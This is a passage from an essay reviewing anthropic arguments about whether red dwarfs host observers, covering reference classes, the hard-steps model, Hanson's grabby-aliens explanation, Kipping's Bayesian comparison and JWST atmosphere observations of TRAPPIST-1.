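In the example above, this favours H1 by 101 to 1, as SSA does. Without the selection step, only $N_G\epsilon$ would remain. That is the same on both hypotheses, so Alice could learn nothing about red dwarfs from the sun's colour, as under SIA. The disagreement is only about whether to include the selection step.

Brewer and colleagues include the selection step because, without it, Alice's existence alone would make her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she began with an open mind across many orders of magnitude. With it, she can rule out only chances of life so low that the universe would probably have no observers. Without the step, Alice reasons like the presumptuous philosopher, so this argument for including it won't persuade anyone who, like Olum, already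 accepts such reasoning. The method also retains a mild form of the doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept.

Their example of two countries shows how little a single observation may prove. Alice was born in Wales and has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has read that Wales and the United States exist but knows nothing of their populations. Let $f$ be the Welsh share of the two populations combined. If she considers every value of $f$ equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that Wales is the larger country. Her Welsh birth multiplies this flat prior by $f$, which gives a probability density of $2f$. The chance that Wales is larger is now

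$$\int_{1/2}^{1}2f\,df=1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$$

The same calculation works if we replace the Welsh with observers who have yellow suns. Observing that our own sun is yellow raises the chance that they outnumber observers with red suns only from 1/2 to 3/4. But it lowers the chance that they make up less than 1% of the total from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so a single observation can still count heavily against an extreme hypothesis. Red dwarfs are so common and long-lived that, if they are good hosts at all, observers with yellow suns may well be a tiny minority. A flat prior gives that possibility very little weight, and anyone who starts by giving it more will have to change their mind further.

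Alice is wrong about Wales. A prisoner from Monaco would likewise conclude that Monaco had a 3/4 chance of being larger than the United States, although only about four in a million of the world's births occur there. If red dwarfs are full of observers, we are in the same position as that prisoner. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method will mislead the few people who get unusual data.

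They use the same example to argue that the choice of reference class is harmless if the class is large enough. Suppose that Alice enlarges her class to include everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger class is

$$f({\rm Wales}\,|\,{\rm UK+N.\,America})=f({\rm Wales}\,|\,{\rm Wales+USA})\times f({\rm Wales+USA}\,|\,{\rm UK+N.\,America})$$

The first factor on the right is the one Alice was asking about, and her evidence bears on it as before. If her prior opinions about the two factors are independent, using the larger class doesn't change her answer. But a class that is too small does change it, because if Alice counts only herself, her selection is certain, the denominator disappears, and she reaches the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion again.

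In one case from Olum's paper, the choice of reference class matters more than this suggests. God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, a human in one of the first ten rooms should favour heads by 100 to 1. If they don't, the odds remain even. The opinions are not independent here, because the coin determines what share of the creatures are human. Brewer and colleagues' rule seems to require including the chimpanzees, since the question is whether they exist. By the same reasoning, our being human would be evidence against red-dwarf planets full of monkeys as well as against red-dwarf astronomers. Premise P2 avoids the conclusion about monkeys because it admits only beings able to understand modern scholarly information.

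Brewer and colleagues also point out that $N_G$ and $N_M$ count individuals rather than civilisations, because individuals have the memories to reason from. Our yellow sun may mean only that civilisations around G dwarfs have more people. If they had a hundred times as many people as those around M dwarfs, M dwarfs could have a hundred times as many civilisations and we would still have an even chance of a yellow sun.

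Alice also knows that the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Adding this to her evidence multiplies the earlier result by $f_G(13.8)$, where $f_G$ is the distribution over time of observers around G dwarfs. There is no corresponding term for M dwarfs, so any life around them could still be mostly in the future. If we expect the timing of life to be similar around both kinds of star, our early date is slight evidence that M-dwarf observers come early too. But $N_M$ includes observers from every era, so a huge $N_M$ makes our yellow sun unlikely even if most of those observers live in the future. Brewer and colleagues conclude that our position counts against M dwarfs having a large majority of all life, though they could have about as much as G dwarfs.

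### Leaving later beings out of the count

Conclusion C5 of the 2018 paper is that if observers in our reference class do not exist in the future, we should expect to find ourselves around a G dwarf today. This is nearly true by arithmetic, since excluding future observers leaves only the calculation for observers alive now. But "expect" is too strong, as it was in C1, because the chance of a yellow sun today is 29% at best and about 8% with the Kepler planet counts. C5 would remove the earliness puzzle, but it would not explain why we orbit a yellow star when red dwarfs are more common.

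Haqq-Misra and colleagues noted that a "doomsday" after which there are no such observers need not mean extinction. Any change that took our descendants out of our reference class would have the same effect, such as moving human minds into machines or evolving for long enough. But as they conceded, post-humans would probably be at least as intelligent as we are, so P2 can't exclude them for lesser ability. They suggested instead that post-humans might have so much more information, or live at such a different pace, that they would no longer think as we do. This doesn't fit P2 either, because a being that has lost interest in a question may still be able to understand it. And changes in our descendants wouldn't affect the beings who might evolve independently around red dwarfs over the next ten trillion years.

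Haussler (2016), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, suggested why even those beings might differ from us. He proposed an "interstellar convergence", in which civilisations soon establish a lasting communication network between the stars. Species that evolve later would learn from this network that they are not alone before they became curious enough to ask whether they were.

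Haussler's reference class consists of the moments at which intelligent beings wonder about their fate. He divided the first half of the starlight that could support the evolution of intelligence into 100 equal intervals, with us in the first. If convergence comes early, all these moments fall in the first interval. If it comes very late or never, they are spread evenly over all 100. Our early date therefore favours early convergence by about 100 to 1. Haussler argued that self-destruction can't explain our date in the same way, because species that wonder briefly and then destroy themselves could still appear at any time. But he conceded that we can't infer from our date whether self-destruction is common before convergence begins.

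The factor of 100 supports Haussler's explanation less than it seems to, because barren red dwarfs would explain our early date about as well. Both theories he compared assume that intelligence keeps evolving at a steady rate for as long as red dwarfs shine. The choice between his explanation and barren red dwarfs therefore depends on which was more plausible to begin with, and his requires a network that reaches nearly every new species for trillions of years, which is a lot to assume. SIA would also cancel his factor, since there would be a hundred times as many lonely observers without convergence. Under P2, a species that developed while receiving news from its neighbours would remain in our class, because it could still understand an astronomy textbook.

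### Evolution at the pace of the star

The 2018 paper's other way of reaching C5 is to suggest that evolution may run at a pace set by the star's lifetime. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu had compared two assumptions about this pace in their book chapter. If intelligence takes about 4 billion years to appear everywhere, most of today's civilisations should be around M dwarfs. If it appears halfway through a star's life, as it did here, it takes about 5 billion years around a G dwarf and 50 billion around an M dwarf, even with the chapter's short stellar lifetimes, so no M dwarf would have a civilisation yet.

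They preferred the second version partly because it places most life in the future, as Loeb and colleagues did. That agreement is weak support, because Loeb's group based their result on the long lives of small stars, not on slower evolution around them.

Haqq-Misra proposed a physical cause in the 2019 paper. Life depends on energy from its star, and he assumed that only light with wavelengths between 200 and 1,200 nanometres is useful. Shorter wavelengths can damage DNA, while longer ones carry too little energy even for solar panels. Earth has received about $1.6\times10^{34}$ joules of useful light in its history. Haqq-Misra supposed that complex life needs this much on any planet, and used models of stars to work out how long it would take to arrive. For a star of mass $M$ the time is roughly

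$$t_{\rm evo}=4.57\ {\rm billion\ years}\times e^{4(1-M/M_\odot)}$$

where $M_\odot$ is the mass of the Sun. Red dwarfs emit mostly infrared light, so even a planet that receives as much total light as Earth gets less that is useful. Below about 0.7 solar masses, the time is longer than the age of the universe, and no planet should have complex life yet. If only the light used in photosynthesis matters, the limit rises to 0.8 solar masses, and if only ultraviolet matters it rises to 0.9.

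Haqq-Misra called the assumption that usable energy is simply proportional to starlight a "gross oversimplification", and the threshold is based on a single planet. But the idea can be tested. Astronomers could look for signs of technology around small stars, where there should be none if the idea is right. Biologists could raise organisms under lamps that imitate different stars and see whether they evolve more slowly under the red ones.

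Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't establish C5. By the formula, complex life would take about 170 billion years to appear around a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass. Such a star shines for about 10 trillion years, so about 98% of its life would still remain. In the ultraviolet version, a star of half the Sun's mass would burn out before complex life appeared, but the smallest stars would still have trillions of years left. Slow evolution can explain why an observer alive today is unlikely to have a red sun, but it removes few of the later observers, so it can't explain why we are alive today.

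For that, Haqq-Misra and colleagues also needed to suggest that life around red dwarfs might operate on such different timescales that its observers would not belong to our class. The 2019 paper provides no evidence for this, and P2 does not require observers to think at any particular speed.

C5 would explain our position if later beings never existed, or if something such as Haussler's network kept them from ever facing our question. Both are claims about the universe that evidence could support or undermine. But if later beings do exist and ask why their sun is red, leaving them out of our class does not explain our position. We would need a reason to exclude them other than that their absence makes us typical. By the standard of Brewer and colleagues, a class without future observers is large enough for asking what share of today's observers have a yellow sun, but too small for asking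 why we live now and not in the far future, which is the question that prompted the 2018 paper.

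## Red dwarfs and grabby aliens as explanations of our early date

Our early date is not strange if the observers of the far future never exist. If red dwarfs are barren, most of those observers won't exist, because hardly any other stars will still be shining. The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors offered a different explanation in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), arguing that expanding civilisations will fill the universe before most of those later observers can evolve, whatever kind of star they would have had.

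They cite the 2018 paper three times, always in lists of earlier work, including one of writers who see the hazards of red dwarfs as "real but not so severe". They object that all the earlier estimates of our earliness except Waltham's leave out the hard steps of evolution.

### Hard steps

A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds a planet's habitable life. The origin of life may have been one. Brandon Carter introduced the model in 1983. Suppose that a step happens on average once in $a$ years, and that a planet is habitable for a much shorter time $T$. The chance that the step happens in time is then about $T/a$. If two such steps must happen in order, the chance is about $T^2/(2a_1a_2)$, and for $n$ steps it is

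$$P\approx\frac{T^n}{n!\;a_1a_2\cdots a_n}$$

Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance if there is one hard step, and multiplies it by 64 if there are six. Medical researchers use the same model for cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in a cell.

On the few planets where every step succeeds, each step takes about $T/(n+1)$ on average, however difficult it is, and about the same time is left at the end. Hanson and colleagues used this to estimate $n$ from Earth's history. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left out of a window of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They settled on six as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range, which is as precise as two intervals from one planet allow.

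### How early we are

When intelligence is rare, Kipping's 2021 calculation corresponds to a single hard step. Kipping took red dwarfs to be 4.97 times as numerous as Sun-like stars and to live 21 times as long, which gives red dwarfs an advantage of about 100 to 1. With $n$ hard steps, the factor of 21 becomes $21^n$. A deadline close to today would give every planet roughly the same time, so the lifetime factor would disappear, leaving only the 4.97.

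| Red-dwarf civilisations for each one around a Sun-like star | One hard step | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 104 | 2,200 | 430 million |
| Deadline close to today | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top row is rough, because it uses average lifetimes and assumes that the steps remain hard even over a red dwarf's whole life. Hanson and colleagues made a fuller calculation of when advanced life should appear:

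$$A(t)\;\propto\;\int_0^{\min(t,\,L_{\max})} s^{\,n-1}\,R(t-s)\,\big[H(L_{\max})-H(s)\big]\,ds$$

Here $A(t)$ is the rate at which advanced life appears at date $t$, $s$ is a planet's age at that date, and $R(t-s)$ is the rate at which habitable stars formed when the planet was born. Planets of age $s$ complete the last hard step at a rate proportional to $s^{n-1}$. $H$ describes how planets' lifetimes are distributed, so the bracket counts the planets that last beyond age $s$ but no longer than a maximum $L_{\max}$.

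According to their abstract, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet lasts beyond 50 billion years. The results in the body of the paper are less extreme. With six hard steps and a maximum planet lifetime of 10 billion years, our date could be as late as the 10.6th percentile, which would hardly need explaining. But if planets can last for more than a trillion years, we are in the earliest 1% under almost every assumption they tried. Small stars would have to be almost completely barren to explain our early date, because even when they favored larger stars by weighting each star by the cube of its mass, we remained in the earliest 1% if $n$ was above 1.5.

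Barren red dwarfs may not be enough either, because K dwarfs also outlive the Sun. If a K dwarf's planet is habitable for 30 billion years and a G dwarf's for 10 billion, then with six hard steps the K dwarf's planet is $3^6$, or 729, times as likely to produce intelligence. There are also twelve K dwarfs for every seven G dwarfs, so about 1,250 civilisations would orbit K dwarfs for each one orbiting a G dwarf, and most would arise long after today. With one hard step, the ratio is only about 5 to 1. Anyone who believes in many hard steps therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit of about 10 billion years on how long any planet stays habitable.

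### The deadline

Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby", or loud, if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and doesn't die out unless another one displaces it. No civilisation like ours can then arise there. Their model has three unknowns, and they estimated each from an observation.

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from our own date. They treated it as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin, whether or not our descendants become one.
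- The speed comes from the fact that we see no such civilisations. If one starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light arrives a billion years before it does (ignoring the expansion of space). At nine tenths of the speed of light, the warning is only about 110 million years. So if they are common, they must be fast, or we would probably see one.

By these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

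The second estimate weakens the explanation. Hanson and colleagues used our date to set the rate, so the model was almost bound to make that date typical. They offer a mechanism that would make our date ordinary, but no independent reason to expect the deadline to fall around now.

The deadline set by grabby aliens also explains the colour of our sun less well than it explains our early date. It leaves five civilisations around red dwarfs for every one around a Sun-like star, so our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star is about 1 in 6. That is unremarkable, but if red dwarfs were barren, we would be certain to orbit a Sun-like star.

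### Kipping's comparison of the explanations

Kipping compared the two kinds of explanation in *Solar Hegemony*, a 2025 preprint published in the *Astronomical Journal* in 2026, using the date at which we exist and the mass of our star. He simulated a million stars and varied two quantities. The first was the mass below which stars have no observers, a limit proposed in what he calls the desolate M-dwarf hypothesis. The second was the window, the longest time for which any planet can produce observers. For 2,115 combinations of these quantities, he calculated how probable our date and our star's mass would be.

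Luck was the worst explanation, with a Bayes factor of about 1,600 in favour of a mass cutoff over luck. The mass cutoff was also favoured by 33 to 1 over a window without a mass cutoff, because a window can explain our date but not our star. Kipping also tested a universal deadline, meant to represent grabby aliens or a cosmic catastrophe. It did about half as well as the window, so the mass cutoff was favoured over it by about 69 to 1, though the deadline was still favoured over luck by about 23 to 1.

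Kipping's preferred version combines a mass cutoff with a window of 10 billion years, which is in line with geological estimates of how long a planet like Earth stays active. This gives the most cautious limit on the cutoff, because the window already explains our early date and the only remaining evidence against red dwarfs is that we don't orbit one. The cutoff is above 0.34 solar masses at 2 sigma (about 95% confidence), which would rule out two thirds of all stars. At 1 sigma (about 68% confidence), the limit rises to 0.74 solar masses, which would also rule out many K dwarfs. When Kipping let the window vary, the 2-sigma limit was 0.45 solar masses.

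The deadline's poor score may come partly from the way Kipping set up the test. A Bayes factor averages a hypothesis's success over all the values its unknowns might take, so the possibility of deadlines too late to explain our date lowers the score. Suppose the deadline could fall at any time between now and 10 trillion years, and that it explains our date only if it falls before the universe is 40 billion years old. The chance that it falls early enough is about 1 in 380 if every year is equally likely, but about 1 in 6 if every tenfold span of time is equally likely. The choice of prior could therefore change the deadline's score by a factor of about sixty.

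A fairer test might compare the best version of each hypothesis, with all red dwarfs barren in one and a deadline just after today in the other. Our star would then favour barren red dwarfs by only about 6 to 1, while our date would favour the deadline, more strongly the more hard steps there are. With six hard steps and K dwarfs that stay habitable for 30 billion years, the date could easily be the stronger evidence. But Hanson's group chose the deadline to fit our date, so they can't count the full fit as evidence for it.

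Kipping acknowledged that someone might start out strongly favouring a universe in which every star is inhabited, simply because it has more observers, and that this could overwhelm his Bayes factor. He called such an extreme prior dogmatic. That dismisses believers in the self-indication assumption (SIA) too quickly. They deny only that our own position is evidence, and can still change their minds about red dwarfs when a telescope finds bare rocks orbiting them.

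### Hanson's reply to Kipping

In a 2024 video, Kipping objected that nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true and that barren red dwarfs are a simpler explanation of our early date. He also objected that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who travel near light speed. He suggested instead that intelligence may be almost inevitable within a few billion years, with evolution following changes in the planet and its star, and that civilisations hardly ever become grabby.

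Hanson answered in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* (2024) that this makes the absence of visible aliens much harder to explain. The observable universe has about $10^{24}$ stars. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like ours and such planets aren't extremely rare, the chance that a civilisation ever becomes visible must be minuscule. Hanson thinks that would be very bad news for our future, and finds it hard to believe because colonising other stars looks physically possible. He finds it easier to believe that life usually fails to advance past an early stage. In 2021, Kipping himself treated the absence of visible aliens as a reason to doubt that intelligence is common.

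Hanson and Kipping disagree less about red dwarfs than it seems. Hanson agreed that it is "modestly surprising" to find ourselves around a star as large as the Sun, and that small stars present more obstacles to life. But he thinks ocean-covered worlds would escape most of those obstacles. He also replied that the aliens' speed is estimated from the fact that we see none in our sky, and that we could measure it if we ever saw them. He is right, but we may not see them for hundreds of millions of years, so Kipping's complaint still has some force.

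Kipping had taken the 2021 paper to predict a 1 in 10,000 chance that we become grabby, but Hanson also pointed out that it makes no such prediction. He and his colleagues had calculated that we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one. If our galaxy has had no others, our own chance of becoming grabby could be high.

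### Observers inside grabby civilisations

The deadline only prevents new civilisations from arising, so observers can still exist after it. Barta (2023), in the draft paper *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argued that this defeats the grabby aliens explanation. If a grabby civilisation fills millions of galaxies, its members should vastly outnumber people on planets like ours. If it is strange that we don't orbit a red dwarf, then by the same reasoning it should be even stranger that we don't live in a grabby civilisation.

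Hanson and colleagues avoid this by counting the places where civilisations begin, which excludes colonists. Barta replied that if we may leave out colonists because we know we aren't colonists, we may also leave out observers around red dwarfs because we know we don't orbit one, which leaves no puzzle to explain. Barta also considered whether grabby civilisations might contain no observers, because they consist of automatic probes or unconscious machines, or because they destroy everything in their path. A civilisation that spreads without limit would outnumber us even with a tiny population density, so it would have to consist almost entirely of probes.

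The objection is decisive against anyone who combines the deadline with the premises of the 2018 paper. Colonists who can cross between galaxies surely count as observers under premise P2. As Brewer and colleagues pointed out, individuals do the reasoning, so anyone who counts civilisations instead has to explain why. The hypothesis that red dwarfs are barren avoids this problem, but anyone who accepts it still has to explain why we don't live in a vast future civilisation descended from our own.

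### Cook's replication

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and tested it under several anthropic rules. The model has eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby. Cook updated on our date, Earth's age and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations.

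Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with only civilisations that are not yet grabby in the reference class, Cook found an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Other priors gave between 64% and 92%. Hanson's group had implicitly used the same assumption and reference class to argue for grabby aliens. In Cook's version, SSA makes our date typical mainly by favouring short-lived planets, so explaining it doesn't require a deadline set by grabby aliens. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the chance that we are alone fell below 0.1%.

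Cook found that both rules count strongly against planets that stay habitable for much longer than Earth. This is unexpected for SIA, because extra observers around red dwarfs made no difference to the SIA argument from our yellow sun. Here, however, civilisations around red dwarfs can expand and take over places where observers in our position would have evolved. SIA favours universes with more observers like us, so it disfavours those where this happens.

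Cook also argued that many hard steps and very long-lived planets are incompatible. If both existed without a deadline, nearly all civilisations would arise on the long-lived planets, and Earth would be a rare exception. The estimate of six hard steps compares Earth only with planets that last about as long, while the earliness argument compares it with all planets. The 2018 paper does not account for this conflict because it weights stars only in proportion to their lifetimes, as if there were one hard step.

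In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), Hanson replied that this restates his own point, that one must give up either many hard steps or long-lived planets unless there is a deadline. He added that Cook's main prior gave the longest habitable lifetime a median of only about 10 billion years, which favored short-lived planets from the start. Cook had already tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years. With that prior, the chance that we are alone fell to 58%, but the chance that no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years rose from 0.3% to 55%. Our position therefore counts heavily against long-lived planets even for someone who began by expecting them, but the extent to which grabby aliens are still needed as an explanation depends on the prior.

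### Atmospheres around red dwarfs

Telescopes can test whether red dwarfs are barren, without assuming anything about random observers. A planet without an atmosphere can't keep liquid water on its surface. If the rocky planets of red dwarfs generally lack atmospheres, we don't need a deadline to explain why nobody lives there.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) has focused most on TRAPPIST-1, the red dwarf with seven close-in planets. Kipping cites JWST observations by Gillon and colleagues (2025), which are consistent with the two innermost planets, b and c, having no atmosphere. Both are too hot to be in the habitable zone, so a lack of atmosphere would not be surprising. TRAPPIST-1e matters more because it is in the habitable zone. Observations of it by Glidden and colleagues (2025) are also consistent with bare rock, but remain inconclusive.

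TRAPPIST-1 has only about 9% of the Sun's mass. Even if none of its planets has an atmosphere, planets around red dwarfs three or four times as massive might have one, and Kipping's most cautious limit rules out observers around stars up to 0.34 solar masses. Astronomy's *Animal life unlikely around a third of stars in the galaxy* (2026) reports a theoretical study that concludes animal life is unlikely around the smallest and coolest red dwarfs, but these number only about half as many as the stars Kipping's limit would exclude.

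Hanson's ocean worlds have some support. McMaster University's *new findings about exoplanets challenge theories of planet formation* describes a 2026 study that found few sub-Neptunes, planets somewhat smaller than Neptune with thick layers of gas, around small red dwarfs. The researchers suggest that planet formation there may favour worlds rich in water. Such a world would still need an atmosphere, or a shell of ice, to keep its ocean from escaping. Firm evidence of an atmosphere on TRAPPIST-1e would show that a temperate planet can keep its air even around one of the smallest stars. That would remove one of the main physical reasons for thinking that intelligent life could not evolve there, though it would not show that it could.
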